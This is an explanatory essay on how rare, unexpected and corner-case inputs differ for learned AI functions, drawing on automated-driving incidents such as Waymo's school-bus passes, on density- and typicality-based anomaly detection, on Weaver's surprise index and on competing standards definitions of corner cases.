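# Rare inputs, corner cases and anomaly detection in AI systems

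## The question and the ideas it rests on

In machine learning, a rare input is one of a kind that seldom occurs, and an unexpected input is one that somebody failed to predict. A corner case is roughly a situation that tests a system hard, though researchers disagree on the definition. Anomaly detection means picking out observations that deviate from some model of what is normal. These ideas matter most where a wrong output can injure someone. Much of the work on them comes from automated driving. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues write in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) that the safety assurance AI needs in this field is "still not in place".

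Engineers often treat these ideas as one. *A-Eye* (2022), a paper on generating difficult scenes for driving software, groups "critical, rare or unusual scenes" together as corner or edge cases. Two driving scenes give reason to doubt that a detector of unusual inputs would also catch dangerous failures, as it would if the ideas were the same.

### A school bus and a duck

In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while a bus shows its stop signals. The taxis would slow down or stop, then drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

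An AI system can mishandle a situation that is neither rare nor unexpected, as Waymo's cars have done with school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars have "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). In *How a driverless car sees the road*, a 2015 talk about the Google project that became Waymo, Chris Urmson pointed to a school bus on the screen and told the audience that the car has to treat it differently from other vehicles. Yet by late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes, and schools in Atlanta had recorded nine.

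Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. The company had designed its software not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. That feature had done no harm of this kind until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstacle to the bus, or to another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way. The fault therefore arose in a common situation that the designers had planned for, because two parts of the software interacted badly. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

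Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025, but most of the violations came after that date, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The software alone does not explain every case. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

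The other scene is older and leads to the opposite answers. One of Google's test cars in Mountain View, California, came upon a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles on the road. Few drivers will ever see this. Urmson said in Government Technology's *Google Tests Autonomous Cars for Weird Situations on Surface Streets* that he "never would have come up with that scenario". John Krafcik, then head of the project, told an industry congress that nobody had written code for it, WardsAuto reported. The car coped because a general rule covered the case. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) gives the rule as "When in doubt, our cars will stop."

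Accounts differ on how well the car coped. Urmson says it slowed down and drove on safely, while Krafcik says it waited for the road to clear. *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* (2014), a news report published closer to the event, reports that the car stopped and would not go farther, and adds that such shutdowns could strand passengers. Nobody was harmed in any version, but a car that won't move serves passengers poorly, so whether stopping counts as a failure depends on whether the car is judged on safety or service.

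### Learned functions and what an average hides

Such a car recognises pedestrians using a learned function, also called a model. A model is a mapping from inputs to outputs that a computer fits to examples, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The input might be a camera image, represented as a long list of numbers, and the output might be "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The model's parameters are adjustable numbers that determine which output each input gets. A deep neural network, the usual kind of model for images, can have many millions of parameters.

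Fitting works as follows. Engineers collect $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct output $y_i$ (the label). They choose a loss $\ell$, a number that is small when the model's output agrees with the label and grows as the two diverge. Training then searches for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

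The search proceeds in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, then shifts all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

The formula contains no term for danger or importance unless an engineer adds one. Suppose the examples fall into kinds (daylight pedestrians, night-time cyclists and so on), where kind $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the data and has an average loss of $L_k$. Training then minimises $\sum_k p_k L_k$. A kind that makes up one example in a thousand has a weight of 0.001. If all kinds start with the same loss, halving the loss on the rare one lowers the total by about as much as cutting the loss on everything else by 0.05%. Training therefore puts little direct pressure on the model to get a rare kind right. The model may still do so if what it learns from common examples carries over.

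Average accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct, has the same weakness. In a test of 10,000 street images, ten of which show somebody in a wheelchair, a model that misses all ten wheelchair users and makes no other mistake scores 99.9%. A model that makes ten mistakes scattered at random gets the same score, even though it probably recognizes most or all of the wheelchair users.

The group that suffers can also be large. The Lamarr Institute's *The path to secure AI* gives the example of a detector that finds every female pedestrian but no male ones. If it gives each output a confidence of 50%, that figure may be right on average but misstate the detector's reliability for both women and men.

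Even a very high average accuracy can be too low for a task. Urmson estimated that a self-driving system makes about 1,000 decisions per mile, and that human drivers make a mistake that leads to an accident about once in 100,000 miles, or once in a hundred million decisions. A system that decided correctly 99.99% of the time would still make a wrong decision about once every ten miles. Most of those errors would do no damage, because the system makes another decision a tenth of a second later, but one cannot tell from the average which errors would cause harm.

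### Distributions and the conditions of use

A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs. At least three distributions matter for any model. The training distribution supplies the examples used to fit it, the test distribution supplies the examples used to grade it, and the deployment distribution supplies the inputs it receives in use. Developers commonly set aside part of their collected data as the test set, so the first two match by design. Greer (2022), in *Rethinking Testing of Machine Learned Models*, objects that estimating the likelihood of error against a reference dataset discourages developers from looking for other failures, including corner cases. She points out that for decades software engineers have also tested how programs behave under stress.

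The match with deployment is much less certain. Machine learning has traditionally assumed that a model will be used under the conditions in which it was trained. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) observe in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of methods for AI safety, that this assumption often fails in practice and that performance then usually degrades. For example, the weather may change, a manufacturer may mount a different camera, or a class of object may become more common than it was in the training data.

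An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Houben and colleagues mention a carnival or a cycling race as events that might deviate strongly from everything in a car's training data. Being OOD is different from being rare. If the training data came from a city that holds a carnival once a year, carnival scenes are rare but in-distribution. If a manufacturer trains a car only on American roads and ships it to Britain, ordinary British traffic is OOD for that car, though common in Britain. Rarity always depends on the distribution, which must therefore be stated. Waymo's fleet as a whole encounters school buses every week, but they may still fill only a small fraction of its recorded video.

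Houben and colleagues note that researchers often use "anomaly", "outlier" and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) as synonyms. An anomaly is better understood as a departure from a stated model of normality, which may or may not be the training distribution. A car standing still on a motorway is an anomaly to a traffic controller even if the training images contain thousands of stationary cars.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system's makers specify that it works, such as certain streets, speeds up to a limit, and weather without heavy storms. The training distribution depends on what data they managed to collect, so the two may not coincide. Makers can also change the domain. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, but responded wrongly by driving on at reduced speed. Waymo excluded more times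 and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads the same day, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The final repair was still in development when it filed the report.

### Monitors, recall and precision

Since no specification or dataset covers everything, engineers often add a runtime monitor, a component that accepts or rejects a model's outputs while the system runs. A simple one might reject the output "road clear" whenever the camera image is nearly black, and hand control to a routine that slows the car. Many monitors score how unusual the input looks, which makes anomaly detection part of the argument that the system is safe.

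Two numbers describe how good a monitor is. Recall is the share of the model's errors that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong. Say a model produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and the monitor flags 80, of which 40 are wrong. Its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and its precision is 40 out of 80, or 50%.

Flagging more outputs usually raises recall but also causes more false alarms. Urmson described the same trade-off for automatic braking, plotting how often a car brakes when it should against how often it brakes when it should not. He remarked that nobody will buy a car that stops at random in town. Precision also falls as errors become rarer. Suppose a better model makes only 5 errors in 1,000 outputs, and the monitor catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags the same share of correct outputs as before. The monitor will raise about 46 flags,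 4 of them justified, so precision drops from 50% to about 9% even though the monitor has not changed.

### Where the question comes from

The survey by Houben and colleagues came out of KI Absicherung, a German research project on securing AI for automated driving. Volkswagen and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS led its 24 partners. Houben and colleagues use the project's definition of corner cases as inputs that lead to unexpected or incorrect behaviour of the AI function. "Unexpected" describes the behaviour, so the input itself need not be unusual. One can argue, they acknowledge, that rarity does not necessarily characterise corner cases, yet rare input data might have the potential to challenge the AI function. They then refer the reader to their pages on outlier detection. The remark about rare inputs, which prompted the present inquiry, is cautious, and no experiment accompanies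 it. It contains or implies three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

**Rarity and unexpectedness differ.** This is a claim about concepts, so a clear example of one without the other can settle it. Any one town very seldom sees a total solar eclipse, but astronomers predict eclipses to the minute. The bus and the duck don't separate rarity from unexpectedness, because the bus was both common and foreseen and the duck was both rare and surprising. They do show that failure is distinct from both properties.

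**Rare data sometimes causes a learned function to fail.** This claim is easy to satisfy and not very useful unless it specifies when the failure happens. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that "not every rare case is difficult", even if it never appeared during development, and that some cases, such as a largely hidden pedestrian, are hard in themselves. A convincing demonstration has to show that scarce training data caused the failure and that the input would have been easier with plenty of examples.

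**Corner-case detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection overlap only partly.** The extent of the overlap depends on how a corner case is defined. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) places corner cases in low-density regions of the training data, where examples are sparse, so a good detector of sparse regions finds them almost by definition. If a corner case is an input that produces wrong behaviour, as in the German project, the overlap has to be measured. Earlier work left the relationship vague. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) called its task "somehow related" to anomaly detection, and *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) suggested OOD methods for one level of corner case, in which the whole setting differs from the training data. Neither description covers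 a corner case in an ordinary setting, such as a stopped school bus on a clear, dry morning in Austin.

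## Rare and unexpected as two different properties

The eclipse example shows that rarity and unexpectedness differ, but it doesn't define either word for an AI system. Without definitions, nobody can say whether a detector of rare inputs also detects unexpected ones. Rarity depends on several choices that people seldom state, and an input is unexpected only relative to the person or system whose prediction failed.

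### Rarity relative to a distribution

Rarity is a relation between a kind of input and a distribution. Let $K$ be a kind of input, such as all camera frames that show an ambulance with flashing lights, and let $P$ be a distribution over inputs. $K$ is rare under $P$ if $P(K)$, the probability that an input drawn from $P$ belongs to $K$, is below some small threshold. Anyone who claims that something is rare therefore has to specify the kind, the distribution and the threshold.

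Whether an input is rare depends on the distribution it is drawn from. In an invented example, one in 10,000 frames from a fleet's cameras across a whole country shows an ambulance. The developers think this is too few to learn from, so they gather more examples until ambulances make up 5% of the training set. One of the cars then works outside a hospital, where 10% of frames show an ambulance. Ambulances are rare across the country, but not in the training set or outside the hospital.

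Whether an input is rare also depends on how finely one divides inputs into kinds. If the kind is "a road scene", no input is rare for a car. If it is an exact image, every input is rare, because a photograph practically never recurs pixel for pixel. Divisions between these extremes also cause problems. Suppose engineers describe each scene by ten attributes, such as weather, time of day and type of road, with five possible values for each. That gives $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A million training images would leave at least about nine in ten of them missing, however carefully the engineers collected the data. Many of these gaps will be harmless, since the model may handle a missing combination using what it learned from similar ones.

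### How representation moves the rare region

Counting can show how rare a kind of input is, but many detectors score single inputs. When an input consists of continuous numbers, such as temperatures, every exact value has probability zero, so these detectors use probability density instead. Density is the probability per unit of length or volume around a point, and the detectors treat inputs in low-density regions as rare. But density depends on how somebody chose to represent the input, because that choice determines the unit of length or volume.

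Consider square tiles whose side $X$, in metres, is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The density is 1 everywhere, so no side length is rarer than any other. Now record the area $Y = X^2$ instead. The probability that $Y$ is at most $y$ equals the probability that $X$ is at most $\sqrt{y}$, which is $\sqrt{y}$. Differentiating gives the density of the area:

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{y}}$$

This density is 5 at an area of 0.01 and falls to 0.5 at an area of 1. A detector that flags the lowest densities will now flag the largest tiles, although all the tiles had the same density when measured by side. The tiles and their probabilities have not changed. A tenth of the tiles have sides between 0.9 and 1, and the same tenth have areas between 0.81 and 1. Squaring spreads them over an interval of length 0.19 instead of 0.1, which roughly halves their density. Image files involve a similar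 choice, because they usually store brightness on a scale that is not proportional to the light.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how far this can go. If a smooth, invertible function $f$ rewrites each input $x$, the density changes as follows:

$$p_{f(X)}\big(f(x)\big) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

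The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the volume around $x$. An invertible rewriting loses no information, so they propose that, given unlimited data, it should never change which objects count as anomalous. Methods based on density break this rule. Under mild conditions, one can find a rewriting that makes the density equal everywhere, which leaves a detector nothing to flag. For a single number, replacing each value by its percentile does this. One can also choose almost any continuous positive scores in advance and construct a rewriting whose densities match them. With two or more coordinates, a rewriting can even swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. These results hold even when the detector knows the true density, so better estimation would not help.

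One of their examples involves no contrived rewriting. They generated a picture of 15,625 pixels, nearly all in shades of black, with about one white pixel in a thousand. A viewer would see the white pixels as the odd ones. But the black pixels are spread over a region of colour space a thousand times as large as the white region, so both colours have a density of about 0.001. A density detector therefore rates white as no more anomalous than black. It flags only a dark grey that is hard to tell from black and has a density of 0.0001. Flagging the grey is reasonable, because it is the rarest of the three, but the detector misses the white pixels.

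Le Lan and Dinh more or less accept the objection that nobody chooses a representation in order to confuse a detector. They answer that ordinary representations are arbitrary too, because manufacturers tune cameras for other purposes and developers resize images for convenience. Their theorems show that when a density detector works, it does so partly because the representation happens to suit the job, but they don't show that such detectors must fail in practice.

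An engineer can avoid the dependence in two ways. One is to use the probabilities of kinds, which no invertible rewriting alters, but then the engineer has to decide where one kind ends and the next begins. The other is to divide the density by a background density, so that the stretching factor, which appears in both, cancels out. The statisticians Stern and Pereira call a ratio of this form, a model's density over a reference density, the model's surprise function. But the engineer has to choose the background density, and for anomaly detection that choice amounts to a guess about what anomalies look like.

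### Dense points that never occur

Even if the representation stays fixed, high density can also be misleading when an input has many coordinates. A camera image can have millions.

One hundred independent draws from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) form a point in 100-dimensional space. The probability density is highest at the origin, where all the draws are zero. The squared distance from the origin is a sum of 100 squares, each of which averages 1, so it is usually near 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The distance itself is therefore close to 10, and nearly always between 8 and 12. Fewer than one sample in ten trillion lies within distance 5 of the origin, although the density at the origin is $e^{50}$ (about $5 \times 10^{21}$) times the density at distance 10.

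This happens because a thin shell at radius $r$ has a volume proportional to $r^{99}$, while the density falls in proportion to $e^{-r^2/2}$. The probability of landing in the shell depends on the product of the two, which peaks just below $r = 10$. Near the origin, the density is highest but the shell has very little volume, so few samples land there.

Coin tosses show the same effect without any geometry. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But almost certainly nobody will ever see it, because it is only one sequence, while more than $10^{28}$ sequences have 60 heads.

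Information theory has a name for the outcomes that do turn up. An outcome is typical if its log-density is close to the average log-density of the distribution. A typicality test flags an input $x$ when the gap is larger than some tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\big|\,H + \log p(x)\,\big| > \epsilon$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$. For the Gaussian, the log-density at the origin is 50 above the average, so the test correctly rejects the origin. In a Gaussian model of images, the image with the highest density would have every pixel at its average value, and it would look like a blur unlike any real photograph.

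The test corrects the error about dense points but still relies on densities, so changing the representation can make it fail. In a representation that makes the density equal everywhere, every input passes. Le Lan and Dinh think unstated assumptions about representation may help explain why density models sometimes assign high likelihoods to images from a dataset they weren't trained on.

### Weaver's surprise index

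None of this yet says when an input is unexpected. The mathematician Warren Weaver took up the relation between improbability and surprise in a 1948 article, *Probability, Rarity, Interest, and Surprise*. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, sets out Weaver's proposal. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$, its surprise index is

$$S_i = \frac{\sum_j p_j^2}{p_i}$$

The numerator is the expected probability, which is the average probability of whatever outcome occurs. The index therefore compares how improbable the actual outcome was with how improbable outcomes of this experiment usually are. If there are $N$ equally likely outcomes, the numerator and the denominator both equal $1/N$, so the index is 1 however large $N$ is. For example, a bridge player can receive any of 635,013,559,600 equally likely hands. Each is extremely improbable but has an index of 1, which fits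 the fact that players aren't surprised by the hands they are dealt.

By contrast, a coin lands on its edge in around 1 in 6,000 throws, according to *Non-Randomness in Coin Flipping* (Schneier, 2009). Heads and tails then each have a probability of just under one half, so the expected probability is also about one half, and the edge has an index of about 3,000. Cook uses the example of how many legs a randomly chosen person has. Two legs has an index close to 1, and any other number has a large index.

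Weaver could not work out the numerator for the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events, but R. M. Redheffer did in 1951. For a large average count $\lambda$, it is approximately $1/(2\sqrt{\pi\lambda})$. For example, if cars pass a camera independently at an average of 100 an hour, the probability of exactly 100 cars in an hour is only about 4%, but the index is 0.7. Exactly 130 cars would have an index of 49.

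The table gives these results together with two cases that cause trouble for the index.

| Outcome | How one groups the outcomes | Probability | Weaver's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any particular bridge hand | Each hand separately | 1 in 635 billion | 1 |
| Thirteen cards of one suit | One-suit hands against all others | 1 in 159 billion | 159 billion |
| Coin lands on its edge | Heads, tails, edge | 1 in 6,000 | 3,000 |
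| 92 heads in 92 fair throws | Each sequence separately | 1 in $5 \times 10^{27}$ | 1 |
| 92 heads in 92 fair throws | By number of heads | 1 in $5 \times 10^{27}$ | $3 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Exactly 100 cars in an hour | By number of cars | 4% | 0.7 |
| Exactly 130 cars in an hour | By number of cars | 0.06% | 49 |

Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead* opens with a run of 92 heads. Most people would call the run astonishing, but *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* argues that it isn't even surprising. The index cannot settle the dispute, because it is 1 if every sequence counts as a separate outcome and enormous if only the number of heads matters. Likewise, the index for a hand of thirteen spades goes from 1 to 159 billion once the player lumps all the mixed hands together. So the index depends on the choice of kinds, just as rarity does.

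The index also behaves oddly in high dimensions. With densities in place of probabilities, an ordinary sample from the 100-dimensional Gaussian, at distance 10 from the origin, has an index of $(e/2)^{50}$, or about 4.6 million. It is this large because points of very high density, which almost never occur, raise the average in the numerator. Averaging the logarithms instead removes the problem and changes the measure to $-\log p(x) - H$, which is zero at distance 10. Apart from its sign, this is the quantity used in the typicality test, so a typical input is about as surprising as the average input.

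The statistician I. J. Good studied the index for multivariate Gaussians in a 1956 paper, listed in *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List*. According to *Potential Surprises* (Hampel, 2011), he also defined a class of surprise measures. Weaver's comparison has also been applied to statistical testing. *Significance testing with no alternative hypothesis* (Howard, 2009) proposes rejecting a statistical model when the data are surprising compared with the other possible outcomes, even if nobody has a better model.

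A more basic objection is that no calculation with probabilities can capture surprise. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, Baras and Na'aman give the example of the exact distance between the reader's face and the page, which no reader expected but none would find surprising. They argue that a fact merits surprise only if it is both unexpected and significant to the person, whether for personal, moral, aesthetic or other reasons. A hand of thirteen spades stands out because the rules of bridge make suits matter. This seems right about the emotion, but for engineering it is more useful to ask first whether an input departed from a prediction, and then whether it matters.

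### Whose prediction, and about what

Hampel writes $s(A \mid B)$ for the surprise of a person with background beliefs $B$ on learning that event $A$ has happened. Surprise ranges from zero to infinity, where infinity means that the person had considered $A$ impossible. It describes a person's knowledge, not a property of nature. A claim that an input is unexpected is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose beliefs are meant.

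An input to an AI system can be unexpected relative to the designer's predictions or the model's. Designers put their predictions into specifications and test plans, but a model may contain no prediction about its inputs. A classifier that outputs "pedestrian, 90%" estimates the probability of the label given the image, not the probability of the image itself. To measure how unexpected the image is, engineers have to add something, such as a density estimate. A model that forecasts the next camera frame already makes a prediction about its input, which engineers can compare with the frame that arrives.

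Developers may expect an input that is missing from a model's training data, or be surprised by one that is common in it. British traffic is new to a car trained only on American roads, but the manufacturer knows that people in Britain drive on the left. In the second case, thousands of training images may carry a photo agency's watermark that no developer has noticed, so the model has been fitted to a feature that would surprise its developers.

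It also matters what the prediction was about. Nobody had foreseen the duck as an input, whereas Waymo had foreseen school buses but not how its cars would behave around them. A model's predictions about behaviour can fail too. If braking software contains a model of how quickly the car slows down, that model will overestimate the braking on ice.

Only some failures of prediction are excusable. Baras and Na'aman describe someone who walks home on their birthday, sees their friends' bicycles parked outside and still doesn't expect a party. The party surprises them, even though they had evidence for it. Baras and Na'aman make the same point about a driver who enters a residential street without expecting pedestrians. So an engineer who investigates an accident has to establish both whether the designers predicted the input and whether they had good reason to predict it. A company that calls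 an input "unexpected" to excuse a failure has usually addressed only whether the designers predicted it.

### Where beliefs and frequencies part

Lightning is rare but expected. Hardly any frame from a car's camera contains a nearby flash. If, for example, a car encounters one every 100,000 hours of driving on average, a fleet that drives a million hours a year will encounter about ten a year. If the flashes occur independently, the chance of a year without any is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. The fleet's designers can therefore be almost certain that lightning will strike near one of the cars, and can test the cameras against it beforehand.

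The designer correctly predicted that flashes would occur, but their exact timing remains unpredictable, so a model that forecasts the next frame will get the frame with the flash wrong. Whether the flash was unexpected depends on the period the prediction covered, just as its rarity depends on whether one counts frames or fleet-years.

An input can also be frequent but unforeseen. A design team might plan carefully for pedestrians but never think of the life-size photographs of people on the sides of buses and vans. In a city centre, a camera might record one every few minutes. Once the designers have seen these photographs in the recordings, the photographs are no longer unexpected, but they appear just as often.

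Surprise can be described as low probability under somebody's beliefs, and Hampel accepts $-\log P(A)$ as a natural measure of it when the probabilities are known. Unexpectedness is then a form of rarity, but under the designer's beliefs, $Q$, rather than the actual frequencies, $P$. Suppose a kind of input makes up one frame in 100 and the designer believes it makes up one in 10,000. Measured as $-\log_2$ of the probability, the designer's surprise at each occurrence is 13.3 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for somebody who knew the true frequency.

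A general inequality lies behind this:

$$-\sum_k P(k)\log Q(k)\;\ge\;-\sum_k P(k)\log P(k)$$

The left side is the designer's average surprise, and the right side is the average surprise of somebody who knows the frequencies. They are equal only if $Q$ and $P$ agree. Rarity and low expected probability would then rank every kind of input the same way, and the objection would hold. Designers' estimates may be nearly right for common kinds, since each day of driving corrects them. For rare kinds there is little data to correct the estimates, so wrong beliefs can last for years. Even if $Q$ and $P$ agreed perfectly, low probability would not be enough to make an input surprising, as the bridge hands show.

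The team that never thought about photographs on buses also assigned them no probability, not even a low one. Hampel says that the surprise at an event a person has failed to think of can be small, very large or infinite. It is small if the person sees at once that they merely forgot a likely possibility. It is infinite if the event contradicts their whole background, and then they must either change their beliefs or find a mistake in the observation. The photographs belong with the forgotten possibilities, since anyone who has stood at a bus stop knows about them. A detector fitted to recordings from the same city would score them as ordinary because they are common there, and engineers could not learn from the recordings what the designers forgot to consider.

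## What counts as a corner case

A photograph of a person on the side of a bus is a corner case under some definitions but not others. Some researchers reserve the term for rare combinations of conditions, while others apply it to any input that the model gets wrong. Still others consider whether the error matters for the task, or whether the training data contained anything similar. Each definition suits a purpose, such as planning tests or choosing recordings for training, and a finding that is true under one definition may be false under another.

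### Rare combinations of conditions

BSI's *Corner case* (2020), the current entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, reads "Rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values within a scenario." A parameter here is a feature of the scene, such as the amount of rain or the speed of the car ahead. A scene with only one rare value is an edge case, according to BSI's *Edge case* (2022).

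Under version 1.0 of BSI's definition, published in January 2020, a situation was a corner case only if the system could cope with each value separately but the rare combination challenged it. Version 2.0, published that June, no longer mentioned the system, and version 3.0 in October only added "two or more". BSI also removed the challenge to the system from its definition of an edge case. As a result, engineers can now list corner cases before anybody has built the vehicle, but they can't tell from the list which cases are difficult.

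The vocabulary is also slightly inconsistent. A note under "edge case" describes a corner case as a combination of rare values, which differs from a rare combination of values. Suppose a fleet does 30% of its driving at night and meets children in 10% of its driving hours, but meets children at night in only 0.1% of those hours. Darkness and children are both common, but the combination is rare.

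This scene would not count as a corner case in aviation. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, defines a corner case in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning as a situation in which at least two parameters of the operational design domain each have a rare value. This definition is stricter because it excludes rare combinations of common values, while any combination of rare values is itself rare. The paper is guidance for companies seeking approval for machine learning in aviation, and it uses the term to separate ordinary from difficult test data. "Nominal" data exclude edge and corner cases, which belong to the adverse conditions under which a company must show that its system is robust.

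Another weakness of the British wording is that it sets no limit on the number of parameters, so almost any scene becomes a rare combination if it is described in enough detail. The European definition avoids this problem because each value has to be rare.

Both definitions depend on somebody having listed the right parameters. If the list covers weather, traffic and time of day but not printed pictures of people, the photograph on the bus cannot be part of any combination. EASA uses the term "novelty" for a related gap, in which data fit all the listed parameters of the operational design domain but engineers would have placed the data outside it if they had used one more parameter. Machine-learning researchers more often use the word for an object of a class absent from the model's training data.

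Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, give a third definition, in which corner cases are combinations of normal operating parameters. Their example is an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. They also mention difficult corner cases that occur often, which they expect designers to find in the normal course of work, so the combination doesn't have to be rare.

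They use "edge case" differently, for a rare situation that needs specific design attention and that the normal design process has missed. The icy road is an edge case only if the combination is infrequent, affects the system in some new way and needs special design work. An edge case also need not be a combination. It can be a light haze that a human driver would hardly notice but that makes the car's perception fail, or something designers had thought impossible, such as ice on a road in the tropics.

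The distinction matters for how companies argue that their vehicles are safe. Arguments based on miles driven commonly assume that failures are random and independent, but Koopman and colleagues point out that an unusual event can affect many cars at once, such as pedestrians wearing costumes at Halloween. They suggest testing essentially all corner cases to discover which are edge cases, though they accept that this will miss some.

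In the British vocabulary, an edge case is a property of the scene, while in the 2019 definition by Koopman and his co-authors it depends on both the scene and the system. Koopman's later essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights is an edge case for a robotaxi. Counting raincoats, boots and red lights would settle the question under the British definition, but the 2019 definition would also require knowing what the robotaxi does.

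### Wrong and fragile behaviour

People who test learned functions often want to find errors, whatever the cause. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) compare the wrong corner-case behaviour of neural networks to logic bugs in ordinary programs. But somebody has to decide whether an output is wrong, and labelling every test image by hand is expensive.

One solution is to compare several models trained for the same task. If one driving model steers left and another steers right on the same image, at least one of them is probably wrong. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) searches for such disagreements automatically. It starts from an image on which the models agree and changes it step by step to make them disagree more. It also tries to activate neurons (the computing units of a network) that earlier tests left inactive. In one example, a driving model correctly turned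 left on the original image, but turned right, towards the guard rail, when the image was darkened slightly. This method cannot find an error that all the models share.

Tian and colleagues need only one model. They change an image in a way that should hardly affect the correct steering angle, such as by adding fog or adjusting the contrast, and check whether the model's steering angle stays about the same. Testers call this requirement a metamorphic relation. Using nine kinds of change, they found thousands of violations in three of the best models from a public self-driving competition. The number means little by itself because it depends on how much change in steering the testers allow.

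Both papers also associate corner cases with rarity. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars and mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car. Random testing would probably miss the mistake because few pictures show red noses. Rarity explains why testers overlook the error, but the output would be just as wrong if red noses were common. Tian and colleagues go further and claim that crashes often happen in rare, previously unseen cases. They support this with a table of three accidents, too few to show how often this happens.

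The German project chose the behavioural sense of the term over the rare-combination sense for its definition. Houben and colleagues add that some corner cases are specific to the type or layout of the network. This follows from the definition, because if wrong behaviour makes an input a corner case, then corner cases belong to a particular model, and its successor will have different ones.

The definition also needs a standard of correctness. A model that reports a pedestrian when it sees a photograph of a woman on a banner has correctly recognised a human figure. This is an error only if the specification asks for real people. The wording "unexpected or incorrect" is also a problem, because behaviour can surprise the designers and still be correct.

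Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, extend the behavioural sense to inputs that the model only just gets right. In slightly simplified notation, their set of corner cases is

$$\{x : f(x+\delta)\neq y(x)\},\qquad 0<|\delta|\le\varepsilon$$

where $f$ is the model, $y(x)$ is the correct label and $\delta$ is a small change to the input. The formula does not specify whether one such change is enough or whether every change must produce an error, but their description fits only the first reading. An input then qualifies if the model misclassifies it, or if it lies close to a decision boundary, the line where the model switches from one class to another.

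For example, suppose a simple model calls any object longer than 2 metres a vehicle, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 metres. A vehicle 1.5 metres long is a corner case because the model misclassifies it. A vehicle 2.05 metres long is also a corner case, although the model classifies it correctly, because shortening it by 0.1 metres would change the answer. A 4-metre car is not a corner case, but it would be if $\varepsilon$ were 3 metres, so how meaningful the definition is depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$.

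In their experiments on handwritten digits and industrial data, Ouyang and colleagues count only misclassified inputs as corner cases, because they regard only these as detectable. The experiments therefore don't test near misses.

### Errors that matter for the task

Testers who treat all errors alike will spend effort on harmless ones. Bolte and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that suddenly enters the camera image. The driving software may not have predicted it, but an aircraft in the sky usually makes no difference to driving. They therefore define a corner case as an object of a relevant class, in a relevant location, that the driving system cannot predict. They wanted to warn a car's driving system of unusual situations and to pick out the few recordings worth storing for further training.

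In practice they treat eight classes of mobile object as relevant, including people, cars and bicycles. None of the 19 classes in their system covers animals, so the system labels an animal as one of the classes it has. A deer on the road therefore counts as relevant only if the system labels it as one of the eight mobile classes. They acknowledge the problem of unknown objects and leave it to a future version.

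The condition about prediction is also doubtful, because a system can predict what a scene will look like and still act wrongly in it. Bolte and colleagues reason that a situation the system can predict will not cause it major problems. But Waymo's cars mishandled stopped school buses, which are easy to forecast from one video frame to the next.

A more general definition replaces the yes-or-no conditions with a number, the expected relevance-weighted loss:

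$$r(x)=\min_{\hat y}\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\,w(x,y,c)\,\ell(\hat y,y)$$

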